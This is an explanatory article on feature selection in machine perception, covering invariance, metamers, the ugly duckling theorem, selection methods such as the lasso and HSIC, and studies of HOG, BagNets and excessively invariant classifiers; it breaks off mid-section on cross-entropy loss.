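# Feature selection in machine perception and why models treat different objects as identical

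## How features decide which inputs a model can tell apart

Machine perception uses computer programs to infer something about the world from images, sounds or other measurements, such as which fruit is on a conveyor belt or which word a speaker said. Each program relies on a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using examples. The model's input is a list of numbers. For a photograph, the list holds a brightness value for each colour at each point, or pixel. The output may be a label such as "lemon", a measurement or a sentence.

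A feature is any property of the input that the model computes and can use, such as a colour, a width, or a pattern of pixels with no name. The features at a given stage, written as a list of numbers, form the model's representation of the input at that stage. Feature selection is whatever determines which properties are on the list. Properties that are left out don't affect the model's output, so the model treats two objects identically if they agree on every feature, however different they look to a person. It can also treat two photographs that look alike to a person differently if a single feature differs.

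### A lemon and a yellow ball

A feature map φ (phi) is the rule that turns an input x into its representation φ(x) at some stage of the model. The model treats two inputs x and x′ as identical at that stage when φ(x) = φ(x′). All the inputs that share a representation with x form its equivalence class, {x′ : φ(x′) = φ(x)}. Every possible input belongs to exactly one such class, so the feature map divides the input space into separate groups whose members the model cannot tell apart at that stage.

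Suppose a model sorts objects under a fixed camera using two features: colour, as one of ten names, and width, in whole millimetres from 1 to 200. A lemon and a yellow rubber ball that are both 62 mm wide have the same representation, (yellow, 62), so the model cannot tell them apart. Ten names and 200 widths give 2,000 possible representations, so the model can separate at most 2,000 kinds of object. More training does not help. If 70 of every 100 objects at (yellow, 62) are lemons and 30 are balls, the best rule available is to answer "lemon" every time and be wrong about the 30 balls. Adding height as a feature does help, because a lemon is longer than it is wide and a ball is not. A wax lemon of the same colour and size would still have the same representation as a real one.

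Real measurements can also fail to distinguish different objects. The 2006 *Oranges, Lemons and Apples dataset* records only the type, height, width and mass of each fruit its compiler bought. Some were cheap, deformed oranges, one of which, according to the compiler, "looks like a lemon". The kitchen scales rounded to the nearest 2 g, so two oranges half a gram apart would often have the same recorded mass.

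A model is invariant to a change T when T leaves the representation φ of an input x the same, so that φ(T(x)) = φ(x), and sensitive to T when the representation changes. The lemon model is invariant to the texture of the skin and sensitive to a coat of red paint. In *Geodesics of Learned Representations*, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) compare two image representations near opposite extremes of invariance. Raw pixel values have no invariance, so shifting a detailed picture slightly to the left changes most of the numbers. Fourier amplitudes come from breaking a picture into waves of different spacing and direction and keeping the strength of each wave but not the position of its crests. Shifting the picture leaves the amplitudes unchanged, which is useful for recognition. Moving the crests of every wave independently also leaves them unchanged but scrambles the picture, so an image built to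 match a photograph's amplitudes may look nothing like the photograph.

Hénaff and Simoncelli also point out that comparing matched images by eye catches only one kind of fault. Raw pixels pass this test perfectly, because the only image with the same pixels as a photograph is the photograph itself, but they keep all the variation that a recogniser should ignore.

The model with colour and width can be given an impractical third feature, the lowest bit of one particular pixel's brightness. Computers commonly store a pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, in eight binary digits, and the lowest digit records only whether the number is odd or even. If the brightness changes from 200 to 201, the bit changes from 0 to 1. No person could tell the two photographs apart, but the model now represents them as (yellow, 62, 0) and (yellow, 62, 1). This artificial model alone provides examples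 for every cell of a table that sorts pairs of inputs by whether people can tell them apart and whether the model represents them differently.

| | Same to the model | Different to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same to people** | Two photographs of a lemon that differ in the lowest bit of a pixel the model does not use | Two photographs of a lemon that differ in the lowest bit of the pixel it does use |
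| **Different to people** | A lemon and a yellow ball of the same width, with the same bit in that pixel | A lemon and a red ball |

If the task is sorting fruit, treating the lemon and the ball as identical is excessive invariance, which means the model fails to respond to a change that people consider relevant to the task. Responding to the flipped bit is excessive sensitivity, because that change does not matter for the task.

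### Why later stages cannot restore a lost difference

Most models compute in stages, each working on the output of the stage before. Let g be everything that comes after φ, so that the model's answer is g(φ(x)). If φ(x) = φ(x′), then g receives the same numbers for both inputs, so g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)). This holds for any g, however large or well trained. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that invariance therefore cannot decrease from one stage to the next in a feedforward model, where information moves only forward through the stages. Later stages can merge equivalence classes but cannot split them. A stage with random output might give the lemon and the ball different labels, but the labels would not depend on which object was which.

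The proof assumes that g receives only φ(x), so its conclusion doesn't follow if g has other information about the input. Suppose a scale under the conveyor belt sends the object's mass, ψ(x), directly to the last stage. That stage then computes g(φ(x), ψ(x)) and can tell the lemon from the ball unless they have the same mass.

Many neural networks contain such routes. A residual connection carries the output of an earlier stage around the next few stages and adds it back in. For this reason, Feather and colleagues matched pairs of inputs inside networks with residual connections only at stages where all the branches meet, which guaranteed that the match would hold at every later stage. A bypass does not always preserve the difference between two inputs, because the network adds the branches together and different numbers can have the same sum (3 + 1 and 2 + 2). *Transformer Injectivity &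 Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) lists cancelling residual connections among the ways in which a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can merge inputs.

Equal answers do not imply equal representations, so the converse of the proof is false. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, writes a model as f = c∘h, where h produces the representation and the head, c, turns it into a prediction. If any extra quantity q(x) is appended to the representation, making it (h(x), q(x)), and the head ignores it, every prediction stays the same, but the representation may now separate inputs that it used to merge. The odd-or-even bit is such a quantity if the last stage of the lemon model labels objects by colour and width alone. The two photographs then have different representations but the same label.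 A claim that a model cannot tell two inputs apart must therefore specify a stage, and the outputs alone do not show whether earlier stages separated the inputs.

### Exact and approximate equality

Some models almost never give different inputs exactly the same representation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only language models, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. It proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different representations at the last position of the text.

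Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' representations as a function of the model's parameters. Under their assumptions, this function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two different prompts, they construct one parameter setting that separates them, which shows that the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn parameters therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two different prompts with the same representation.

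The proof assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round. Von Strauss tested models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the internal values to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a modest number of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The result also concerns text, whereas images go through steps such as resizing, which provably makes some different pictures identical before a network receives them.

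It would be a mistake, I think many readers would agree on reflection, to conclude that language models notice everything.

Two representations may differ slightly and still lead to the same next word at every later step, so experimenters usually count two inputs as matched when the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) falls below some threshold. This approximate equality is not transitive, because x can be within the threshold of y, and y within the threshold of z, while x and z are too far apart to match. The inputs therefore form overlapping neighbourhoods rather than separate classes, and experimenters need to justify their choice of threshold.

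### People merge inputs too

Metamers are physically different inputs that an observer registers as the same at some stage of processing. The observer can be a person or a model, and the oldest examples come from human colour vision.

Light reaching the eye has a spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each wavelength. The retina has three types of cone cell for colour vision, and each type responds to a differently weighted sum of that energy. A spectrum sampled every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 gives 31 numbers, which the cones reduce to three. The spectrum can therefore change in at least 28 independent ways without changing any cone signal, as long as the energy at each wavelength doesn't become negative.

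*How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* (Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two different lights that look the same. Single-wavelength light at 580 nanometres looks yellow, and the right mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres looks identical to it. The difference is lost in the cones, at the first step of vision, and no later process in the brain can recover it, for the same reason that no g can separate the lemon from the ball.

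A second look under different light can reveal a difference that the first look missed. Two fabrics may match under shop lighting and clash at home, because a new light source changes the spectra they reflect. Outdoors, sunlight and skylight arrive from different directions with different spectra, so tilting a surface has a similar effect. Tilting gives the cones a second input, from which they discard different information, but it does not recover what they discarded from the first. Morimoto and colleagues simulated 20,132 measured surfaces at 81 tilts in ten recorded lighting environments. Among the pairs that matched at some tilt, a person with normal colour vision could in theory separate 88.5% outdoors and 81.5% indoors by tilting them. The simulation did not test whether people actually do this.

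Whether a merge counts as an error depends on the task. Metamerism is a problem for the fabric buyer, but colour screens rely on it to show yellow by mixing red and green light. The ESIEE course notes *Representation Learning* explain that a classifier may benefit from ignoring small shifts of a picture, but a model that estimates position cannot ignore them, because position is what it has to predict. Merging the lemon with the ball is an error on a fruit line but harmless in a machine that picks a box by width. People sometimes hide messages in the lowest bits of a picture, so even the odd-or-even bit matters to someone looking for them.

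### How features get selected

A person can choose the features. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) begin their checklist by advising anyone with domain knowledge to construct better features by hand. One of their examples is the "bag of words", which represents a document by how often each word occurs in it. This discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same representation. Practitioners often remove the rarest and most common words, so documents that differ only in a removed word also get the same representation.

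An algorithm can also choose the features from a list that someone has already drawn up. This is the narrower, technical meaning of feature selection, which Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) define in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* as picking k features from a larger set while keeping predictive performance competitive. When the algorithm drops a feature, the model can no longer tell apart inputs that differ only in that feature.

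Filter methods score features with a statistic before any model is trained. A common score is the correlation between a feature X and the label Y, cov(X, Y) / √(var(X) · var(Y)), which detects only straight-line relationships. If lemons are of middling width and the balls on the belt are either much smaller or much larger, the correlation between width and "lemon" can be near zero, and the filter may discard a feature that separates the two almost perfectly. Wrapper methods avoid this problem by training a model on different subsets of the features and comparing the results. Forward selection, which *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a widely used wrapper, starts with no features and keeps adding the most significant one until performance peaks. Embedded methods select features while the model trains, for instance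 by penalising the use of many variables.

None of these is consistently the best. Ebiele and colleagues cite a count of 129 new methods between 1990 and 2020, and say it is still very difficult to predict which will do best on a given problem. In the 28 studies of filter methods they examined, the newly proposed methods beat every rival on an average of 78% of the datasets, probably partly because the researchers chose which datasets and rivals to report.

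Most current image and sound models learn their features during training. The designer chooses the general form of the network and supplies examples, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on those examples. The features are whatever the adjusted parameters compute. According to MIT's *Representation Learning* course notes, the early layers of a network trained to classify images respond to edges and simple colours, the middle layers to textures and parts of objects, and the deepest layers to whole objects and scenes. These descriptions come from inspecting trained networks. Because nobody wrote the features down beforehand, no list shows what the network leaves out, and researchers have to find out by experiment which inputs it treats as identical.

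## Why no choice of features is neutral

A designer cannot avoid choosing features by using all of them, because the objects would then form no natural groups. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, proved that if every possible feature counts equally, any two different objects have the same number of features in common. A lemon then resembles a red ball as much as it resembles another lemon. Watanabe named this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this measure an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

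### The ugly duckling theorem

*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) sets out the argument in three premises about predicates. A predicate is a description, such as "is yellow", that is true or false of each object.

1. Any two different objects have the same number of predicates in common, and each also satisfies that number of predicates that the other does not.
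2. Each predicate corresponds to one property, so the number of predicates two objects share is the number of properties they share.
3. How much two objects resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many each has without the other.

It follows that all pairs of different objects resemble each other equally, a conclusion Blumson calls "barely believable".

Counting predicates proves the first premise. Given n distinct objects, we treat two predicates as the same if they are true of exactly the same objects. A predicate is then a choice of true or false for each object, so there are 2^n predicates in all. A predicate that is true of two particular objects can be either true or false of each of the other n − 2, so the two objects share 2^(n−2) predicates. By the same reasoning, another 2^(n−2) are false of both, so the two objects agree on 2^(n−1) predicates.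 These counts are the same for every pair of objects.

With three objects there are 2³ = 8 predicates:

| Predicate | Lemon | Yellow ball | Red ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a lemon or a ball | yes | yes | yes |
| is yellow | yes | yes | no |
| is a ball | no | yes | yes |
| is a lemon or is red | yes | no | yes |
| is a lemon | yes | no | no |
| is a yellow ball | no | yes | no |
| is red | no | no | yes |
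| is a red lemon | no | no | no |

The lemon and the yellow ball share two predicates, "is a lemon or a ball" and "is yellow". Two others, "is red" and "is a red lemon", are false of both, so the pair agrees on four. The other two pairs also share two predicates and agree on four. If resemblance is the number of predicates a pair shares divided by the number true of at least one of the two objects, it is 2/6, or one third, for every pair. The proportion stays at one third for any finite number of objects.

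The second predicate shared by the lemon and the red ball is "is a lemon or is red", although most people would say the two objects have nothing in common. Nobody would normally use this predicate to sort anything, but it adds as much to the count as "is yellow" does.

A post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps explains the theorem in terms of features. A model with k yes-or-no features can represent objects in 2^k ways, and combining the features with logical operations gives 2^(2^k) derived features. In a model with ten features, two objects that differ on one feature look almost the same, and two that differ on all ten look completely different. If the model uses every derived feature instead, the two objects in each pair agree on exactly half of them. The first pair looked more similar only because the model used the original ten features, which the post describes as being "biased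 towards the given feature set".

The lemon and the yellow ball are still in different equivalence classes, because some predicates separate them, but the theorem leaves no reason to put the lemon closer to one ball than to the other. A model that learns from examples needs such a reason. Suppose the training data label the lemon "fruit" and the red ball "not fruit". Two predicates in the table fit these labels, "is yellow" and "is a lemon". The first makes the yellow ball a fruit and the second does not. With more objects, it is still true that exactly half of the rules that fit the training labels put any given unseen object in each class. A model can predict the yellow ball's label only if something favors one rule over the other.

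### Ways out of the theorem

The proof needs extra assumptions if there are infinitely many predicates, and Blumson considers whether one could reject those assumptions. Rejecting them would not avoid the problem, because the finite case does not need them and its conclusion is just as absurd. The finite case also covers image models, since there are only finitely many possible photographs of a fixed size with whole-number brightness values.

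The second premise is easier to dispute. "Is yellow" seems to name a real property of a lemon, whereas "is a lemon or is red" seems to be only a grammatical construction. Philosophers call the view that only some predicates name properties a sparse conception. It requires a rule for which predicates to keep, and Blumson shows that several natural rules fail. If we keep only predicates that are true of something, we remove "is a red lemon" from the table, but no pair shared that predicate, so every pair still scores one third. If we keep only the most specific predicates, one for each object, no two objects share anything and every pair scores zero.

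The philosopher David Armstrong proposed an influential rule that allows properties made with "and" but bans those made with "or" or "not". If "yellow" and "ball" both name properties and some object has both, then "yellow ball" names a property too. But "yellow" is true of exactly the same things as "yellow, or a yellow ball", which joins two properties with "or". The rule bans that unless "yellow" and "yellow ball" are the same property. By the same argument, "ball" and "yellow ball" are the same property, so "yellow" and "ball" are too. Each object then has only one property, and any two different objects again score zero. Blumson takes this argument from John Bacon, who published it in 1986.

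A hand-picked list of properties works, and Blumson does not claim that every sparse conception fails. If the list contains only "yellow" and "ball", the lemon and the yellow ball share one property, the two balls share one, and the lemon and the red ball share none. Most people would give the same answer, but it depends on somebody having picked the list.

Blumson's own solution is to reject the third premise and give properties different weights. Selecting features is then a special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. It seems reasonable to require that a predicate made with "or" weigh no more than either of its parts, which stops "is a lemon or is red" from outweighing "is red". Blumson first tries setting each weight to one minus a penalty that adds up as probabilities do. If red and yellow have equal penalties, as do orange and purple, this gives "red or orange" the same weight as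 "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look much more alike. Blumson therefore allows the penalty for an "or" predicate to exceed the sum of its parts' penalties. The two predicates can now have different weights, but the constraint does not determine what those weights are, or whether colour should count for more than shape.

Nelson Goodman, whose essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) made the argument familiar to philosophers, thought that a feature's weight reflects its importance, which shifts with context and interest. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, illustrate the problem with a barber's pole, a zebra and a horse. Suppose the zebra and the horse share "animal" and "four-legged", and the zebra and the pole share "striped". If each feature has a weight of 1, the zebra is closer to the horse, by 2 to 1, but raising the weight of "striped"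 to 3 makes it closer to the pole, by 3 to 2. Medin and colleagues argue that psychologists know quite a bit about the respects in which people compare things, and they do not conclude that similarity is useless. Some of this knowledge comes from errors, since people are more likely to confuse things that are more similar.

Logic does not rank features, but regularities in the world make some choices of features much better than others for a given task in given surroundings. Objects that are yellow, dimpled and pointed at both ends nearly always contain sour juice, whereas "is a lemon or is red" predicts almost nothing else about the objects it covers. An animal that saw no more resemblance between two tigers than between a tiger and a bush would probably not survive long. Machine learning would not work at all without such regularities. But these regularities vary, so no choice of features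 is neutral. Colour separates lemons from limes in most shops but is little help with a crate of unripe lemons, which are green.

### How algorithms choose

Filters, wrappers and embedded methods all search the training data for these regularities, but they differ in which ones they can detect. The simplest filters score each feature alone and keep the few with the highest scores. This takes little computation, since twenty features need only twenty scores.

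A wrapper trains a model for every subset it tries. Twenty features have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, so in practice wrappers search only some of them. Forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, trains at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 models, but it never tries most combinations.

The best-known embedded method is the lasso, which fits a linear model by finding the weights β that minimise

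Σ (y − β·x)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The first sum is the error over the training examples (x, y). The second is a penalty on the size of each weight, and the designer sets its strength, λ. This penalty can remove features altogether. For a single feature that would get a weight of c without the penalty, the lasso minimises, after rescaling, ½(β − c)² + λ|β|. Moving β from zero towards c at first reduces the error at a rate of |c| and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. If |c| is no larger than λ, moving β does not reduce the total, so β stays at zero. Otherwise β ends up closer to zero than c by λ. With λ = 0.3, a feature with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with c = 0.2 gets zero and drops out of the model. A penalty on the square of the weight, ½λβ², would shrink the second feature's weight to about 0.15 and keep it in the model.

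Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 removes the second feature, so the designer's choice of λ affects which objects the model can tell apart.

### Features that are useless alone

Scoring features one at a time can fail completely. Suppose a machine packs two gloves in each box, and the pair is wearable if one is left and the other is right. All four combinations of left and right are equally common.

| First glove | Second glove | Wearable |
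|---|---|---|
| left | left | no |
| left | right | yes |
| right | left | yes |
| right | right | no |

The two features together determine the label. This pattern, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, is called exclusive or (XOR). Half of the boxes whose first glove is a left one are wearable, and so are half of those whose first glove is a right one. The second glove is equally uninformative by itself. Each feature alone is statistically independent of the label, so its correlation with the label is zero, as is every other measure of dependence between them.

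A filter that scores each feature alone drops both features. Every box then has the same representation, and the model can only guess. Keeping only the first feature doesn't help, because it merges left-left with left-right and right-left with right-right, and each merged pair contains one wearable box and one useless one.

Forward selection can also fail here, because neither feature alone improves the first model, so the search may stop before trying them together. A wrapper that starts with both features and tries removing each one will keep both, because removing either lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. The lasso sets both weights to zero, since no weighted sum of the two features predicts the label. It would succeed if someone first added a third feature, "the two gloves are for the same hand".

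Real data are rarely so balanced, but a small imbalance can also mislead a filter. Suppose 60% of second gloves are right-handed and first gloves are evenly split. Boxes with a left first glove are wearable 60% of the time, and boxes with a right first glove 40% of the time. If right counts as 1 and left as 0, the first feature has a correlation of −0.2 with the label, while the second feature's correlation is still zero. The filter would keep the first feature and drop the second, and a model using only the first could be at most 60% accurate.

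An obvious remedy is to score sets of features together. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, proposed doing so with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly a set of features X and a label Y depend on each other. It uses two kernels, k and l, functions that return a number for how alike two inputs are. For two examples (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) drawn independently,

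HSIC = E[k(X, X′) · l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] · E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2E[ E[k(X, X′) | X′] · E[l(Y, Y′) | Y′] ]

where E is the average over random draws. When there are two equally common labels, this is proportional to how much more alike the features of two examples are, on average, if the examples share a label than if they do not. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if the features and the label are independent. It gives each glove alone a score of zero and the two together a positive score, so it keeps both.

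Yet Liu and Ruan (2024) proved in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* that the set with the highest HSIC can also leave out a feature that matters. Their counterexample has two features that both carry information about the label, one more than the other. Suppose, for example, that half the objects on a belt are lemons and half are balls. A colour test identifies 90% of each correctly, a firmness test 80%, and the two tests' errors are unrelated.

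Two objects of the same kind get matching colour results with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two objects of different kinds with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, a gap of 0.64. For firmness, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32. Both tests match with probability 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.56 for objects of the same kind and 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.06 for objects of different kinds, a gap of 0.50. If the results are coded as +1 and −1, a standard Gaussian kernel has a value of 1 for an exact match and only about 0.02 for a mismatch on a single test, so HSIC is nearly proportional to the gap between the two match probabilities. The colour test alone therefore scores higher than both tests together, and the firmness test is not selected.

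The firmness test did carry extra information. When both tests indicate a lemon, the object is a lemon with probability 97%. When colour indicates a lemon and firmness a ball, the probability is 69%. A model with only the colour test merges these two groups and assigns 90% to both. It is just as accurate as a model with both tests, since colour is the better guide whenever they disagree, but it cannot identify the doubtful objects for a second check. If there is a third test as reliable as firmness, with errors unrelated to those of the other two, using colour alone also lowers accuracy. A majority vote of the three would be right 92.8% of the time, but the gap for all three falls to 0.36, so selection by HSIC still keeps only colour and the model stays at 90%.

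More data would not help, because Liu and Ruan prove their result for the true distribution, with no sampling error. They show that every kernel in a wide family, including the Gaussian, has such a counterexample, even if the features can have continuous weights. Their result does not extend to HSIC-Lasso, a regression method with a lasso penalty. Another method does guarantee a sufficient set, but it takes more computation. It chooses features so that the rest carry as little information as possible about the label once the chosen ones are known.

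### Pictures reduced to edges

A designer can also restrict a model by fixing in advance what kind of feature it can compute. For years, many systems for finding objects in photographs used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides an image into small cells and, for each cell, records how much the brightness changes in each of several directions. The result is a rough map of where the edges are and which way they run.

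In HOG, an edge can move within a cell without changing the cell's histogram. Brightening the whole image or raising its contrast makes no difference either. HOG also does not explicitly record colour, so a yellow ball and a red ball with the same outline and shading would have nearly the same representation.

In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) investigated why a detector built on HOG made mistakes that looked absurd, such as finding a car in a stretch of water. They reconstructed images from the HOG features. Many images share each HOG representation y, so the reconstruction has no unique answer, and searching directly for an image x whose representation φ(x) minimises ‖φ(x) − y‖² gave noisy results.

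Their best method used two dictionaries of about a thousand entries each, learned from about a million image patches. Each entry in the first dictionary, U, is a small piece of an image, and the matching entry in the second, V, is its HOG pattern. To reconstruct an image from its HOG descriptor y, the method finds a small set of coefficients α for which Vα is close to y, then uses the same coefficients to build the image Uα.

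The researchers tested the reconstructions on 2,000 image windows containing objects. Online workers sorted each reconstruction into one of 20 categories, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The workers were right 38.3% of the time with the dictionary method and 19.1% with the standard diagram of HOG, which draws the edge directions as short lines. Doctoral students in computer vision were right only 23.3% of the time with the diagram.

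The researchers then reconstructed some of the detector's most confident false alarms on a standard set of photographs. The detector had found chairs in buses and people in cherries. These errors made no sense in the original photographs, but in the reconstructions the false alarms looked like the objects the detector had reported. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove them.

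That conclusion is plausible, but the reconstructions are weaker evidence for it than they look. When the researchers trained the dictionaries on colour images, the method often coloured grass and sky correctly from HOG alone. It filled in what usually accompanies a pattern of edges, and it may have made the false alarms look more like cars or people in the same way. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a longer account, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues also acknowledge that detectors make many kinds of error and limit the conclusion to these failures.

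A second experiment replaced the learning algorithm with people. Workers looked at reconstructions of about 5,000 windows per category, chosen from the detector's top results, and judged whether each contained the object. The researchers averaged 25 judgements per window. People matched the detector on cars, did slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people, and showed the most room for improvement on cats. They were almost perfect when they saw the original photographs of the chair windows. Some of that gap must come from detail lost in reconstruction, since a much slower method that ran for days recovered more of it. Still, if people can barely beat the detector using the same features, the learning algorithm was probably not the main problem.

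HOG also keeps differences that people miss. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, the background looks black to people. Because HOG amplifies faint edges, an image reconstructed from the HOG features shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him.

### Pictures reduced to patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) imposed a different restriction, on a network that learns its own features. They describe their BagNets as a variant of ResNet-50, a standard network. BagNets, the visual counterpart of the bag of words, can use what is in each small patch of a picture but not how the patches are arranged.

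A BagNet turns each square patch of an image into 2,048 numbers and uses them to compute how strongly the patch supports each possible label. It averages this evidence over all the patches and chooses the label with the highest average. To stop the network from combining information over larger areas, the researchers replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters, which mix neighbouring positions, with 1 × 1 filters. Training still determines which features the network computes inside a patch.

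On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the network's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of the pictures when it used patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224 × 224 input. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the area, the figure was 80.5%. That equals the result of AlexNet, the network that began the move to deep learning in image recognition, which was not restricted to small patches. Earlier bag-of-features systems, which used hand-designed features, had reached at most 75%.

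A BagNet treats any two pictures as identical if they contain the same collection of patches, however they are arranged. Because it averages the evidence from the patches, pictures with different patches can also get the same result. In Brendel and Bethge's example, five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the network does not check whether there is a frame between them.

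Because the final score is a simple average, the researchers could also see which patches decided each answer. The patches that best identified a tench, a large fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, since people tend to hold up a tench for photographs. The network identified book jackets by their text, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites that had writing on them. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber in the picture had edges like an apple's.

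A model can score highly on ImageNet while completely ignoring how an object's parts are arranged. Ordinary photographs seldom show loose wheels without a bicycle, so a model that treats the two as identical rarely loses accuracy on a test made of ordinary photographs.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether several unrestricted networks ignore arrangement, since the BagNet results alone do not establish this. They scrambled pictures in a way that roughly preserves the local features in VGG-16, a widely used network, but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although the researchers describe the scrambled pictures as much harder for people. They also covered separate parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of covering each part add up exactly to the effect of covering them all, provided the parts are far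 enough apart. In VGG-16, they nearly did so for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so they resemble a bag of patches less closely.

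## Different to people, identical to the model

Brendel and Bethge limited BagNets to small patches, so it isn't surprising that a BagNet could mistake five loose wheels for a bicycle. Networks without this limit also miss differences that are obvious to people. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that let them see exactly what its classifier ignored. They found that the classifier ignored most of what determines how a picture looks.

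Jacobsen and colleagues define excessive invariance relative to an oracle, o, which determines what each input shows and can be a person or the task's true labelling rule. A model is excessively invariant if it treats two inputs x and x* as identical even though o(x) ≠ o(x*), as with the lemon and the yellow ball of the same width.

### Same representation, same scores or same label

A classifier usually ends by computing one score, called a logit, for each class. It converts the scores into probabilities and outputs the label with the highest one. "Identical" can therefore have a strong or a weak meaning. For a given input x, Jacobsen and colleagues define the sets of inputs that give the model

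- the same representation as x at some inner stage,
- the same scores as x for every class, or
- the same label as x.

Each set contains the one above it, because equal representations lead to equal scores, and equal scores to the same label. (Jacobsen and colleagues print the last inclusion the wrong way round, which must be a slip.)

It is often harmless for two different pictures to share a label. ImageNet has only a thousand labels, so a good classifier must assign "tench" to many photographs of different fish in different hands. Sharing all thousand scores is worse, because the pictures then also have the same confidence and the same second and third choices. Sharing an inner representation is worse still if other systems use it, because they can't use it to tell the pictures apart either.

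### Swapping what the classifier ignores

An ordinary network discards information at many stages, so it is hard to work out what it has lost. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem with an invertible network, which loses no information before its last step. In its simplest form, each building block splits its input numbers into two groups, a and b, and outputs a and b + t(a), where t is a small learned network. Because the output includes a, we can compute t(a) and subtract it to recover b. A stack of such blocks, F, turns an image of d numbers into d other numbers, and running the stack backwards restores the image exactly.

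The classifier uses only C of the network's d output numbers, the logits zₛ, one for each class. It does not use the other d − C numbers, zₙ, which the researchers call nuisance variables. They combined zₛ from one image with zₙ from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. This image must have exactly the same class scores as the one that supplied zₛ, whatever it looks like.

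The method also works with two numbers. Let F(a, b) = (a + b, a − b), and suppose the classifier uses only the sum. F maps the input (3, 1) to (4, 2) and the input (1, 5) to (6, −4). Combining the sum from the first with the difference from the second gives (4, −4), which F⁻¹ maps to the input (0, 4). The classifier gives (0, 4) and (3, 1) the same output because both sum to 4.

In the experiment, images that combined one picture's zₛ with another's zₙ looked like the second picture, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. If zₛ contained everything that makes a picture show a tench, combining a tench's zₛ with a dog's zₙ would instead give a picture of a tench, perhaps against the dog's background. Several quite different pictures gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers could also turn virtually any digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten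 digits, into any other without changing the scores.

The network was not an unusually poor classifier. Its first guess was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. To test whether invertibility caused the failure, the researchers also attacked ResNet-152, which is not invertible. They adjusted the pixels of various pictures in 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between each picture's 1,000 logits and those of another picture. The same failure appeared, although this time the logits matched only approximately.

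A model can have this fault and still get a perfect score, as a simpler task shows. The inputs are points in 100 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 10, and the model has to decide which sphere a point is on. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network on 500,000 points, and it correctly classified all 100,000 held-out points. Yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained only on the ignored numbers, zₙ, was also 100% accurate and did not fail on these points, so zₙ did contain the radius.

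They also describe a rule designed to have this fault. It computes a point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates and labels the point "outer" if the result exceeds 5.5. The result is about 0.995 for a typical point on the inner sphere, whose radius is 1, and about 9.95 for one on the outer sphere, whose radius is 10, so the rule is right for practically every random point. If we raise the last coordinate of a typical inner point to about 9.95, the point moves to the outer sphere, but the rule still computes 0.995 and labels it "inner". More random training points would not expose the problem, because almost none of them owe nearly all their distance from the centre to one coordinate.

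### Why a good score does not require every relevant feature

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Once p is close to 1 for every example, using another feature can hardly reduce the loss. If the training data contain only lemons and red balls, in equal numbers, colour and shape each carry one bit of information about the label, and the two together also carry one bit. A model that uses colour therefore gains no further information about the label from shape.

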